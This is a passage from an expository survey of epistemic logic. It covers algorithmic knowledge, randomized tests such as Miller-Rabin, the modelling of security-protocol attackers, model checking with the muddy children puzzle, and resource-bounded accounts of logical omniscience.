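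These two players differ in both data and algorithm, but one can vary each separately. Suppose a player holds a ten and a six, so that only an ace (which can count as one), two, three, four or five is safe to draw. The single pack of 52 started with 20 safe cards, and 16 of them were among the 20 cards dealt in earlier rounds. The only other card on the table is a ten. This leaves 29 cards in the pack, four of them safe. Let φ be the statement "fewer than a fifth of the remaining cards are safe".

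A player who paid no attention to the earlier rounds doesn't implicitly know φ, because her information is compatible with most of the safe cards still being in the pack. A better algorithm would not help, since no sound algorithm could return "Yes" on her data. A player who remembers every card but has no method for working out what remains implicitly knows φ. Her algorithm returns "?", and she needs a new algorithm to do better, but no new data. A card counter has both the data and the algorithm, so she has algorithmic knowledge of φ.

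With encryption, it is less obvious what counts as data. The owner of a secret key and an eavesdropper both implicitly know the contents of an encrypted message, but only the owner has algorithmic knowledge of them. Halpern and colleagues note that a modeller can treat the key either as data or as part of the decryption procedure. If the key is data, the owner and the eavesdropper could run the same program on different data, whereas if it is part of the procedure, they run different programs on the same data.

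Even if one treats the key as data, it differs from the cards a player remembers. Each remembered card rules out some situations and so adds to the player's implicit knowledge. Having the secret factors of a published RSA number saves an enormous amount of computation, but it adds no information in the standard model's sense, because even an eavesdropper already knows the factors implicitly.

People who design secure systems have to reason about an attacker's algorithm. The sender usually knows which messages an attacker may have intercepted but is unsure whether the attacker can decrypt them. Halpern and Pucella (2012), in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, use implicit knowledge to describe what honest participants can conclude about the system and algorithmic knowledge to describe what the attacker can compute. The claim that agent 1 knows the secret is safe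 from agent 2 has the form K₁¬X₂(…), where the brackets contain a statement about the secret.

Dolev and Yao described the standard attacker in this field in 1983. She can separate joined messages and decrypt anything she has the key for, but she cannot break encryption any other way. In Pucella's example, she intercepts a message m encrypted with key k₁; the decryption key for k₁, itself encrypted with k₂; and the decryption key for k₂, unencrypted. Her algorithm uses the unencrypted key to obtain the decryption key for k₁, then uses that to read m. If she had missed the unencrypted key, the algorithm would return "?".

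Because this algorithm consists of inference rules, her algorithmic knowledge does obey laws. For example, if she algorithmically knows that she has an encrypted message and the key that decrypts it, she also algorithmically knows that she has the content. Pucella proves that for any fixed set of rules, one can mechanically derive a complete list of laws that hold for agents who reason by those rules.

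But the result of such an analysis depends on the algorithm the modeller gives the attacker. Halpern and Pucella illustrate this with a contrived protocol called Duck-Duck-Goose, in which an agent sends her secret key one bit at a time. Anyone listening implicitly knows the key by the end, but the Dolev-Yao attacker has no algorithmic knowledge of it because the attacker's rules don't include putting the bits together. Halpern and Pucella would give the attacker an algorithm that checks for this trick. A real attacker may still use a trick that the modeller hasn't thought of, so a proof that the attacker lacks algorithmic knowledge only covers attackers who use the algorithm in the model.

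### Algorithms that use chance

Trial division would take far too long on a 200-digit number, so people commonly test whether numbers of this size are prime with algorithms that make random choices, such as the widely used Miller-Rabin test. To test an odd number n, the algorithm halves n − 1 repeatedly until the result, d, is odd. It then picks a random number a between 1 and n − 1 and calculates the remainders of aᵈ, a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ and so on when divided by n, squaring each remainder to get the next and stopping just before the exponent reaches n − 1.

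If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. This is because a raised to the power n − 1 always leaves remainder 1 when n is prime, and the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. So if neither condition holds, n must be composite.

For 8,633, n − 1 is 8,632, which is 8 × 1,079, so d is 1,079. If a is 2, the remainders are 5,965, 4,632 and 2,419. The first is not 1 and none of them is 8,632, which proves that 8,633 is composite. The calculation takes fewer than 20 multiplications but doesn't produce a factor. By contrast, with trial division and a budget of 10, the agent could confirm a factor but couldn't find out that the number was composite.

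A composite number can also pass the test by luck. For any odd composite number, the probability of passing one round is at most 1/4, and often much lower. For example, 8,633 passes for only 22 of the 8,632 possible values of a. The probability that a composite number passes ten rounds with independent choices of a is at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million.

The original definition of algorithmic knowledge doesn't cover randomized algorithms. Given the same statement and data, such an algorithm may return "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next, so Xᵢφ has no definite truth value. In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella (2005) considered giving statements probabilities instead of truth values. But the probability of "φ and ψ" can't be computed from the probabilities of φ and ψ alone. Multiplying them, for instance, gives the wrong result if ψ is the negation of φ.

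They instead treat the outcomes of the coin tosses as an additional input. For a given sequence of heads and tails, the algorithm always returns the same answer, and Xᵢφ is true or false relative to that sequence. The probability that the algorithm returns "Yes" is the total probability of the sequences that make it do so. The agent does not know in advance how the coins will fall, so it now implicitly knows something only if it is true for every possible sequence. As a result, an agent may no longer implicitly know whether it has algorithmic knowledge.

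An algorithm that uses chance can still be sound. Halpern and Pucella let the Dolev-Yao attacker also guess r keys at random. They assume she can recognise when a key has worked, so she never claims to have a message she does not have. Guessing rarely helps her. If the messages she has intercepted use k of N possible keys, and k is less than half of N, the probability that guessing gives her a message she could not otherwise read is less than 1 − e^(−2rk/N). With one key in use, 2⁵⁶ possible keys and a million guesses, this bound is about 3 in 100 billion.

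### Reliability and evidence

The Miller-Rabin test is not a sound way of answering "is n prime?", because it sometimes returns "Yes" for a composite number. To describe how good such an algorithm is, Halpern and Pucella define reliability for algorithms that always return "Yes" or "No" to the question at hand. An algorithm is *(α, β)-reliable* for φ if

- in every state where φ is true, it returns "Yes" with probability at least α
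- in every state where φ is false, it returns "Yes" with probability at most β.

A perfect algorithm would be (1, 0)-reliable. Halpern and Pucella give the example of a robot with a sensor that measures the distance to a wall. The reading is correct half the time, one unit too low a quarter of the time, and one unit too high a quarter of the time. To decide whether the wall is at most 10 units away, the algorithm returns "Yes" if the reading is 10 or less. It always answers correctly if the wall is within 9 units or at least 12 units away. At a distance of 10 it returns "Yes" with probability 3/4, and at 11 with probability 1/4. These are the worst cases on either side of the threshold, so the algorithm is (3/4, 1/4)-reliable.

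One round of the Miller-Rabin test is (1, 1/4)-reliable for "n is prime", since a prime always passes. (Halpern and Pucella use a weaker bound of 1/2 for Rabin's test and call it (1, 1/2)-reliable.) With "Yes" and "No" swapped, the same round is (3/4, 0)-reliable for "n is composite". It can miss a composite number, but its "Yes" is never wrong. An agent that gets "Yes" for "8,633 is composite" therefore has the same guarantee as one that has found a factor, but no number of rounds can give an agent such a guarantee for "7,919 is prime".

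It is tempting to say that after ten successful rounds, the number is prime with a probability of at least 999,999 in a million. But one in a million is a bound on the probability of "Yes" if the number is composite, which is different from the probability that the number is composite if the answer is "Yes". To get from one to the other by Bayes' rule, one needs a prior probability, that is, the probability that the number was prime before anyone tested it. Halpern and Pucella do not want to assume one, because nothing in the model says where the number came from. For this reason they interpret the answer as *evidence*, with a weight that depends only on the algorithm. In the simplest case, where "Yes" has one fixed probability if φ is true and another if φ is false, its weight in favour of φ is

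w = P("Yes" if φ is true) / [P("Yes" if φ is true) + P("Yes" if φ is false)].

For example, suppose Bob wants to know whether a coin is double-headed or fair. He tosses it once and takes heads as a "Yes" for "double-headed". The weight of a "Yes" is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. If "Yes" has different probabilities in different states, as with the robot's sensor, it has a range of weights. Halpern and Pucella prove that a "Yes" from an (α, β)-reliable algorithm always has a weight of at least α/(α + β), provided α and β are not both 0 and the agent's information does not already rule φ out. A "Yes" for "n is prime" therefore has a weight of at least 4/5 after one round of Miller-Rabin and more than 0.999999 after ten.

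Someone who does have a prior probability p can combine it with the weight. The probability of φ after a "Yes" is

wp / [wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)].

About one in 460 randomly chosen 200-digit numbers is prime. If every composite number passed a round with probability 1/4, about 115 composite numbers would pass for every prime that did. A randomly chosen number that passed one round would therefore have less than a 1% probability of being prime, even though the weight of the evidence is 4/5. If it passed ten rounds, the probability would be about 99.96%. These figures are pessimistic because most composite numbers are much less likely to pass, but they show how much the weight and the probability can differ.

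An agent without a prior can use the formula in reverse to find how high a prior it would have to assume to reach a given probability. If a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm returns "Yes", φ has a probability of at least 0.9 as long as its prior probability was at least 0.01. Halpern and Pucella suggest that this may be enough assurance for the agent to act.

A further problem arises if the agent's local data includes the number n, as it normally would. If n is prime, it is prime in every situation compatible with the agent's local state, so there is no situation in which φ ("n is prime") is false to compare with. The weight of evidence for φ is therefore 1 before the algorithm has contributed anything, and the definition of evidence makes the agent logically omniscient again.

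To avoid this, Halpern and Pucella bring back impossible worlds. For each number in the agent's data, they include one world where it is prime and others where it is composite. The composite worlds differ in how many values of a would reveal that the number is composite. At least some of these worlds contradict arithmetic, but the agent cannot tell which. With these worlds in the model, a "Yes" for "n is prime" has a weight of at least 2/3 by their bound, as it should. Algorithmic knowledge can be defined without impossible worlds, but Halpern and Pucella need them to describe how much evidence a fallible test gives an agent about a number it already has.

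## Checking a statement against a model instead of proving it

Much early work in AI, such as Konolige's model, stored an agent's knowledge as a collection of sentences and credited the agent with whatever it could prove from them. In *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving* (1991), Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi proposed using a model instead. The modeller describes the situations that could arise and specifies which of them each agent can tell apart. *Model checking* then tests whether the statement "the agent knows φ" is true in a given situation. *Theorem proving* shows that a statement follows from axioms, and therefore holds in every model of those axioms.

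The two approaches differ most in how they handle what an agent does not know. Take a knowledge base, a program that stores what a user tells it and answers questions. Suppose the user has told it only p. The statement "the knowledge base does not know q" does not follow from p, so nobody can prove it from p. *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1994) follows Halpern and Vardi's proposal and models knowledge bases as multi-agent systems. In such a system, the local state "told only p" occurs at some points where q is false, so the knowledge base does not know q. Someone working with axioms would have to add one for this ignorance, and more for what other agents know about it.

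### The cost of each method

A formula is *valid* if it is true at every world of every model. For the standard logic with two or more agents, deciding whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and all known methods for solving one take exponential time in the worst case.

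Checking a formula in one finite model is much easier than proving it. The checker goes through the parts of the formula from shortest to longest and marks the worlds where each part is true. The model specifies where the basic statements are true, and the marks for "not φ" and "φ and ψ" follow from earlier marks. For Kᵢφ, the checker takes each group of worlds that agent i cannot tell apart and marks the whole group if φ is true at every world in it. A formula has no more parts than symbols, so the time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. The model's size is the number of worlds plus the number of pairs in the agents' indistinguishability relations.

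Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that the PSPACE result does not imply that it is hard to work out what an agent knows in a particular situation, because that task has essentially nothing to do with validity.

### Three muddy children

The muddy children puzzle shows how the checks work. Fagin and colleagues analyse it with a method they credit to Halpern and Vardi. With three children there are eight worlds, each written as three digits. In world 110, children 1 and 2 are muddy and child 3 is clean. Each child sees only the other two foreheads, so no child can tell apart two worlds that differ only in that child's own digit.

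Suppose all three are muddy, so the actual world is 111. Child 1 also considers 011 possible. She is clean in that world, so she does not know that she is muddy. The same check fails for child 2 because of 101 and for child 3 because of 110. At each of the eight worlds, every child considers possible another world where their own forehead is different. If the father asked his question now, all three would therefore say no whichever world was the actual one, and their answers would rule out no worlds, however many times he asked.

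When the father announces that at least one child is muddy, he rules out world 000, in which none are. He then asks whether any child knows if their own forehead is muddy. To find out what can be learned from the answers, one checks at each remaining world whether some child knows.

| Question | Worlds left before it | Worlds where some child knows | Worlds left if all say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | 100, 010, 001 | 110, 101, 011, 111 |
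| Second | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110, 101, 011 | 111 |
| Third | 111 | 111 | – |

At the first question, child 1 knows that she is muddy in world 100, because the only other world she considered possible was 000, which has already been eliminated. In world 110 she doesn't know, because she still considers 010 possible. Child 2 doesn't know either, because she still considers 100 possible, and child 3 doesn't know because she still considers 111 possible. Three "no" answers therefore eliminate the worlds with one muddy child. At the second question, 010 and 100 are gone, so in world 110 children 1 and 2 would both say yes. Nobody says yes, which eliminates the worlds with two muddy children. Only 111 is left, and all three children say yes to the third question.

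It may seem odd that the announcement helps, since each child could already see two muddy foreheads. Let p be "at least one child is muddy". Before the father speaks, everyone knows p, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. To see what is missing, one can check whether child 1 knows that child 2 knows that child 3 knows p, or K₁K₂K₃p:

- p is true at seven worlds, all except 000.
- K₃p is true at six. Child 3 cannot tell 001 from 000, so 001 drops out too.
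- K₂K₃p is true at four: 100, 110, 101 and 111. Child 2 cannot tell 011 from 001, or 010 from 000.
- K₁K₂K₃p is true nowhere, because each of those four worlds looks to child 1 like one where K₂K₃p is false.

The model has eight worlds and, counting each world as indistinguishable from itself, 48 pairs. The formula has four parts, so the check takes a small multiple of (8 + 48) × 4 = 224 steps. Once world 000 is removed, p is true at every remaining world, and so is any formula made by putting "knows" operators in front of p. Fagin and colleagues say that p is then *common knowledge*. If the father had instead told each child privately, without the others noticing, p would not be common knowledge.

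These checks concern implicit knowledge, and eliminating worlds works only if the children are perfect reasoners and this is common knowledge too. Suppose child 2 is the only muddy one but is too slow to work it out, and answers "no" to the first question. Child 1 sees one muddy forehead, hears three "no" answers, and eliminates the actual world, 010. She is left with 110 and says she is muddy, though she is clean. Child 3 makes the same mistake. Both reasoned correctly from a model that leaves out the limits on another agent's reasoning.

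### A billion worlds

The main difficulty with model checking is the size of the model. Every independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of worlds, so 30 facts give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. With 30 children, the children's relations also contain about 64 billion pairs of worlds. A large computer can handle that, but with 60 facts, a machine that examined a billion worlds per second would need more than 36 years to look at each world once. The comparison with theorem proving is therefore a little unfair, because the time bound for model checking applies only after someone has written down the model. A short list of axioms can describe a model with far more worlds than anyone could list.

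Modern checkers often avoid listing the worlds. One technique uses *binary decision diagrams*, which are flowcharts that test one fact at a time and merge identical parts. To represent the worlds left after the father's announcement to 30 children, the diagram checks whether child 1 is muddy, then child 2, and so on, and accepts the world at the first yes. It needs 30 tests to describe a billion worlds. After later rounds the condition becomes "at least k children are muddy", which takes at most 240 tests for any k.

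The muddy children puzzle is unusually well suited to a small diagram, because only the number of muddy children matters. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that some functions, such as the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers, have no small diagram, whatever the order of the questions. Alessio Lomuscio and Franco Raimondi showed in 2006 that checking statements about time and knowledge is PSPACE-complete if the model is given as a set of concurrent programs instead of a list of worlds. So the advantage over theorem proving can disappear in the worst case, though many practical models have enough structure for these techniques to work.

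It took some years for anyone to apply model checking to systems of agents. *Logic Column 19* (2007), a survey of the field, credits the first contribution to Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov, who studied agents that remember everything they have observed. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) lists four programs that check statements about knowledge: MCK, MCMAS, Verics and MCTK. In the last three, an agent's knowledge depends only on its current observation. The muddy children see the same foreheads throughout and learn only from earlier answers, so a modeller using one of these three programs would have to include a record of those answers in what each child currently observes.

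### Who has the model?

Halpern and colleagues remark that an agent can do "a limited form of model checking" if its local algorithm is sound, meaning that the algorithm's definite answers agree with the agent's implicit knowledge. The agent runs the algorithm on φ to check whether Kᵢφ is true at the present point. This is limited because it covers only statements about what the agent itself knows in its present local state, and it gives no result when the answer is "?".

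An obvious objection is that the agent, unlike the designer, usually doesn't have the model. A child could perhaps keep track of eight worlds, but not a billion, and a simple robot may not represent alternative situations.

But the agent doesn't need the model if the designer works out a suitable test in advance, like the test for an acknowledgement in the bit-transmission example. In the puzzle, the test is that a child who sees k muddy foreheads should say yes to question k + 1 if nobody has said yes before. With 30 muddy children, each of them sees 29 muddy foreheads and says yes to the thirtieth question. The children only have to count, and nobody has to examine the billion worlds, because the designer can prove by induction that the rule works for any number of children.

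This answers part of the objection. An agent without a model can reliably give the answers that model checking would give. But the objection is right that the agent may be unable to tell whether its algorithm is sound. The counting rule is sound if all the children follow it, but it leads to the mistake described above if one child is too slow. A child following the rule runs the same program in both cases, and only someone who knows about the slow child can tell them apart. The rule also gives no answer to questions its designer didn't anticipate, such as whether child 2 knows that child 3 is muddy.

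Model checking is even less help to an agent that wants to know whether 8,633 is prime. The model specifies which basic statements are true at each world, so if "8,633 is composite" is a basic statement, the checker only looks it up. Whoever built the model had to do the division, and the time bound for model checking doesn't include that. For the muddy children, by contrast, the basic facts are easy to write down, and the hard part is working out from them what the children know.

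### Machines that carry information without storing sentences

In the 1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling designed machines whose designer does all the reasoning in advance. Their approach, *situated automata*, defines what a machine knows by how its states correlate with the state of its environment. A component in state *a* carries the information that φ if φ is true whenever the component is in state *a*. The machine does not need to store φ as a sentence or derive it from other sentences. This definition is the standard truth condition for Kᵢφ, with the component as agent i. *Logic Column 19* names Rosenschein as one of several people who independently developed the model of runs and local states.

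Suppose a robot has two sensors, one for the corridor on its left and one for the corridor on its right. Each sensor's wire is on only if its corridor is blocked, but a sensor may miss an obstacle and stay off. The two wires lead into an AND gate, whose output is on exactly when both inputs are on. If the output is on, it carries the information that both corridors are blocked, but if it is off, it carries no information about whether they are, because a sensor may have missed an obstacle.

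Now suppose the output passes through a delay, which holds each signal for one clock tick. When the delayed wire is on, it carries the information that both corridors were blocked one tick ago. It carries the information that they are blocked now only if obstacles can't move away within a tick. The circuit is the same in either case, so the information its states carry depends on the environment. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986), Rosenschein and Kaelbling analysed machines this way, starting from gates and delays, and introduced Rex, a language for building machines with provable properties of this kind.

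Such a robot can turn round as soon as the wire comes on, within a fixed time and without any inference. This makes situated automata a good counterexample to the view that a machine must store a sentence to act on the information in it. But the definition also brings back logical omniscience, so the wire carries even the information that 8,633 is composite. The robot can act on the information about the corridors because the designer connected the wire to the motors, but nothing in the circuit lets it act on the fact about 8,633. In terms of algorithmic knowledge, one could treat the wire as a small local algorithm that returns "Yes" to one question when it is on and "?" to everything else.

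### Checking reasoners with limited time and memory

A designer can also model the agent's reasoning, with the contents of its memory as the states, and check whether the agent can reach a conclusion before it runs out of time or space. Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and their colleagues have developed this kind of verification since the 2000s.

To see what a checker can find out, suppose an agent can load the sentences A, B and D from storage and has three rules: A and B yield E, E and D yield F, and F and A yield G. It can apply a rule only while both premises are in its working memory, which has a fixed number of cells. Each load or inference takes one step, and a new sentence may overwrite one already in memory, including one of its own premises.

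With three cells, the agent can derive G in six steps. It loads A and B, derives E in place of B, loads D, and derives F and then G, keeping A in memory throughout. With two cells, it needs seven steps. To derive F it must hold both E and D, which leaves no room for A, so it has to load A again. With one cell, it can never derive anything. A checker can establish all this by searching the possible contents of the memory, of which there are at most 42 with three cells and 22 with two.

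If the agent's information includes the truth of A, B, D and the three rules, it implicitly knows G from the start. But if its local algorithm just looks up whether a sentence is in working memory, it has algorithmic knowledge of G only once it has derived G. Model checking can therefore establish that an agent with two memory cells cannot have algorithmic knowledge of G within six steps.

In *Model-Checking Memory Requirements of Resource-Bounded Reasoners* (2006), Albore, Alechina and colleagues treated whether a derivation exists as a planning problem and gave it to an automatic planner. They found that the memory required can be hard to work out even for simple problems, and that it is closely related to the length of the derivation. In *Verifying Time, Memory and Communication Bounds in Systems of Reasoning Agents* (2009), Alechina, Logan and colleagues extended the approach to agents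 that share their conclusions, and also limited the number of messages. If a second agent held D in the example, the first could not derive G without receiving at least one message.

A result of this kind shows that a derivation exists within the limits, but not that the agent will find it. For example, an agent with three cells will never reach G if it keeps reloading A and B. To show that an agent will reach G, the designer must also model how it chooses its next step. Large models are a problem here too, since there are more than 17 trillion ways to fill ten cells with different sentences from a stock of 100.

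## How much computation still counts as knowing

The 1994 definition of algorithmic knowledge does not limit how long a round may last. An agent that tries every possible divisor can therefore count as knowing the factors of a 200-digit number, even if each round takes longer than the age of the universe.

This is hard to accept when an agent has to act on what it knows. *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (Soysal 2023) gives the example of a baseball outfielder who would need three hours to calculate where the ball will land. He doesn't know where it will land in any sense that would help him catch it.

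### Limits on time and steps

In 1987 the logician Rohit Parikh wrote that "real knowledge is not a set but a behaviour", which Soysal quotes to explain the motivation for algorithmic accounts. On this view, finding out what someone knows means asking them and seeing what they answer. Parikh also allows for a limit on resources, after which the agent gives up.

*Logical Omniscience in the Many Agent Case* turns the questioning into a game for money. Agents mark each statement on a finite list "yes", "no" or "don't know". A correct "yes" or "no" earns a dollar, "don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs m × k dollars, where m is the number of worlds in the model and k is the number of statements. With eight worlds and five statements, the fine is $40. Suppose an agent considers all eight worlds equally likely, and a statement is true in seven of them. If she marks it "yes", she wins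 a dollar with probability 7/8 and loses $40 with probability 1/8, an average loss of more than $4. A sensible agent therefore answers "yes" or "no" only when she is certain. A reckless agent may still guess, so inferring what an agent knows from her answers requires an assumption about how she treats risk.

A behavioural definition helps to explain how people learn from deduction. Someone who has followed a proof can answer a question that she couldn't answer before, and on a behavioural definition this is a gain in knowledge. The puzzle is that if a conclusion is already implicit in the premises, deduction seems to teach nothing, and anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic already knows all its theorems. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, traces this puzzle back to Plato's *Meno*.

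Yoram Moses's *Resource-Bounded Knowledge* (1988) applied a similar idea to distributed systems, limiting what a process knows to what it can compute with its resources. In step logics, knowledge instead grows with time. An agent that draws one conclusion at each moment needs a million moments to reach the end of a million-step chain, whereas Konolige's agent believes the last statement from the start.

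In step logics, an agent knows only what it has already deduced. This definition needs no cut-off, but it seems to count too little as knowledge. In an example of Soysal's, Ola can add 2 to any number that ends in 2. She has never thought about 19,822, but if someone asked, she would immediately say that 19,822 + 2 is 19,824. It would be odd to say she didn't know this until she heard the question.

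H. N. Duc's 2001 doctoral thesis makes the time limit part of the logic. His formula Kⁿφ means that the agent, if asked about φ, can reliably derive the answer "yes" within n units of time. "Reliably" means that the answer is correct and that the agent itself selects a suitable procedure, rather than finding one by chance. K^∃φ means that the agent can do this in some finite time. Duc calls this implicit knowledge, but it requires more than implicit knowledge in the standard model, because the agent must have a procedure that reaches the answer. If φ is "8,633 is composite" and the agent that uses trial division does one division per unit of time, K²⁴φ is true but K¹⁰φ is false.

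When their special methods fail, Duc's agents fall back on a general theorem prover, so K^∃φ holds for every theorem φ of their logic. Soysal objects that this ties knowledge too closely to proof, since someone can know a theorem because she remembers hearing it from an expert. Soysal also finds it slightly counterintuitive to have a separate notion of knowledge for each n, when people ordinarily seem to have just one.

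Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, credit Duc with the idea of using complexity theory but say that he left it largely undeveloped. Duc's logic does not specify the functions that determine how many steps each kind of reasoning takes. As a test case, Artemov and Kuznets want a theory of knowledge to explain why many people can learn a non-losing strategy for tic-tac-toe, while nobody has found one for chess. A logically omniscient player would have one for both games.

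### From trivial steps to omniscience

A limit on computation seems to conflict with the idea that competent reasoners don't miss obvious consequences of what they know. The *collapse argument* makes the conflict precise:

1. A competent agent knows whatever follows from its knowledge by one application of a standard rule of inference, such as modus ponens.
2. Every logical consequence of its knowledge can be reached by a chain of such applications.
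3. Therefore, a competent agent knows every logical consequence of its knowledge.

The argument is valid. By the first premise, the agent knows the first conclusion in the chain, then the second, and so on to the end. So an agent that misses any consequence, however remote, must also miss some trivial one. Soysal attributes this form of the argument to Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper, and notes earlier versions by Bjerring and by Mark Jago. Artemov and Kuznets similarly doubt that any model can make an agent rational while avoiding every form of omniscience, because even the most complex inference consists of simple steps.

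To test the first premise, suppose an agent has stored p₀ and 25 conditionals, from "if p₀ then p₁" to "if p₂₄ then p₂₅". Each use of modus ponens takes one step, looking up a stored sentence takes none, and the agent knows whatever it can work out within 20 steps. It then knows p₂₀ but not p₂₁, which takes 21 steps to prove from p₀, even though p₂₁ follows in one step from p₂₀ and a stored conditional. The first premise is therefore false for this agent, even though the agent never misapplies the rule.

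The premise seems plausible because it is easy to overlook the steps an agent needs to reach the starting point of an inference. Soysal distinguishes between what is easily accessible given what one already knows and what is easily accessible overall. The agent needs only one step to get from p₂₀ to p₂₁, but it needs 20 steps to reach p₂₀ first.

Answering a question can change such an agent's local state and therefore what it knows. Suppose somebody asks it about p₂₀ and it says "yes". If it stores that answer, it can now reach p₂₁ in one step and p₂₅ in five, so it won't say "I don't know" when asked about p₂₁ next. This answers the objection that the agent would behave absurdly in conversation. If it keeps working and storing its results, it can eventually reach the end of any chain, just as a mathematician can spend years on a proof. But if the chain is long enough, the agent never knows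 every consequence of what it has stored.

The second premise can also fail, because some agents don't have a complete set of rules. The Dolev-Yao attacker's rules, for example, give her only parts of messages she has intercepted, so an algorithm can apply them repeatedly until nothing new appears and finish in polynomial time. She can therefore know everything that follows by her rules, even if it takes a thousand decryptions, without being omniscient. Pucella proposes modelling "feasible" explicit knowledge this way, using deductive systems for which an efficient algorithm exists. This approach doesn't help with an agent who understands ordinary logic but is short of time.

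### Is the cut-off arbitrary?

There seems to be no reason to give the agent in the example a limit of 20 steps rather than 19 or 21. The number also depends on what counts as a step, since a modeller could count finding a conditional and applying it as one step or two.

However, we can reject the first premise of the collapse argument without knowing where the limit lies. If an agent can take only N steps and the chain of inferences is longer than that, the agent knows the Nth conclusion but not the next one. This is a counterexample to the premise for any finite N.

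Soysal assumes a limit of a few seconds for human knowledge but allows the limit to vary with context. This follows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who accepts that no natural line separates easily accessible information from the rest, and thinks the line may fall in different places in different situations. Suppose a student needs a minute to find out that 8,633 is composite. It would be natural to say that she doesn't know this in a quiz where she has three seconds to answer, but does in a two-hour exam.

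Varying the limit makes the boundary vague, but many cases are still clear. Suppose the context leaves open any limit from 15 to 22 steps, and an agent needs 12 steps to work out φ, 12 to work out ψ, and one more to combine them. Whatever the exact limit is, she knows φ and knows ψ, but she doesn't know "φ and ψ", which takes 25 steps. Soysal therefore holds that an agent can determinately fail to know a trivial consequence of what she knows. Jago accepts that such failures happen, but holds that they are never determinate.

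Fixing a limit in advance, even an arbitrary one, is also useful to someone building an agent, because it can make reasoning take much less computation. In *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018) studied a logic with *belief levels*, which roughly measure how deeply an agent reasons. They found that in the part of the logic without quantifiers ("for all" and "there is"), reasoning is tractable if the level is constant. If the level is instead part of the input, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which they describe as harder than classical reasoning.

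### Coming to know and already knowing

Bjerring and Skipper avoid the collapse argument by describing competence as an ability to gain beliefs. In their 2019 model, as Soysal explains it, the formula ⟨n⟩Bφ means that the agent can come to believe φ through n steps of logical reasoning. A consequence is trivial if the agent can infer it within n steps, for a small n that depends on her cognitive resources. A competent agent needn't already believe the trivial consequences of her beliefs, but she could come to believe any one of them through a short piece of reasoning.

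If n is 20, then p₂₀ is a trivial consequence of what the agent in the example has stored, but p₂₅ is not. Once she has derived p₂₀, p₂₅ becomes a trivial consequence of her new beliefs. The model has no rule that would give her all these beliefs at once, so it doesn't make her omniscient.

One of Soysal's two objections concerns people like Ola, who can answer a question immediately. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that the streets are wet if it rains. If she would say at once that the streets are wet, she seems to believe this already, and her belief explains why she can answer. But in Bjerring and Skipper's model, she comes to believe it only after a step of reasoning.

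The other objection is that the length of a proof is a poor measure of how hard it is for an agent to reach the conclusion. Someone who has memorised a theorem can state it immediately, however long its proof is. Conversely, a short proof can be hard to find, and an agent may not find it or even be able to. If ten inferences are available at every step, there are 10 possible one-step proofs, 100 two-step proofs and 1,000 three-step proofs, so an agent that searches blindly may have to try over a thousand before it finds a three-step proof of the conclusion.

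The second objection seems stronger to anyone who cares about what agents can actually do, because it requires no view about what belief is. It also applies to the budget of 20 steps. The chain from p₀ to p₂₅ has only one sensible inference at each point, so finding the proof takes as many steps as the proof contains. In most reasoning the search takes more steps than the proof, and the limit should then apply to the whole search.

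In Soysal's own model, an agent believes φ if her algorithm returns "Yes" to φ within a short time ε. She knows φ if the algorithm is also *veridical* about φ, meaning that it doesn't return "Yes" if φ is false or "No" if φ is true. ("No" here means that φ is false, whereas in the 1994 definition it means that the agent doesn't know φ.) On this account, someone who knows how to recognise even numbers already knows that 8,634 is composite, but may not know that 8,633 is.

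The model combines this condition with impossible worlds. For belief, a world is accessible to the agent if every statement that gets a quick "Yes" is true there and no statement that gets a quick "No" is. She believes whatever is true at all accessible worlds, which includes every statement with a quick "Yes". It includes nothing else, because one of the accessible worlds is an impossible world where those statements and no others are true. Soysal can therefore keep the idea that learning rules out worlds, which the 1994 definition gives up, and can treat the objects of knowledge as propositions instead of sentences.

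Soysal makes two other criticisms of the 1994 definition. It defines knowledge in terms of verbal answers, which leaves out people who can act on information they cannot express. It also requires very little competence, since an agent may have a sound algorithm that never answers "Yes". Soysal suggests additional rules for competent agents. For example, if an agent would eventually say "Yes" to φ and to ψ, she should eventually say "Yes" to "φ and ψ". If the first two answers take i and j units of time, the third should take at most i + j + k, for some small k. She should also say "Yes" to "not φ" exactly when she says "No" to φ.

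These rules are deliberately weak. Suppose the library visitor says "Yes" to "it is Monday" and to "it is not the case that it is Monday and the library is not closed". The rules forbid her to say "No" to "the library is closed", because she would then have to say "Yes" to "it is Monday and the library is not closed", which she has denied. But she may still answer "?". Ruling out that answer would require a similar rule for "if", which Soysal allows. Such rules do not make her omniscient within ε as long as they only concern what she would *eventually* say.

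A further rule would require a competent agent to accept each part of a conjunction at least as fast as the whole. Soysal mentions a possible counterexample from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In their example, people tend to think a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Someone might likewise accept a conjunction that sounds typical faster than one of its parts.

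Being veridical about φ is only a minimal condition for knowledge. A program that always returns "Yes" is veridical about "the number I was told is composite" if the number happens to be 8,633. Soysal would allow stronger conditions, such as requiring the algorithm to be right about φ in similar situations too. The program fails this condition if the number could easily have been a prime.

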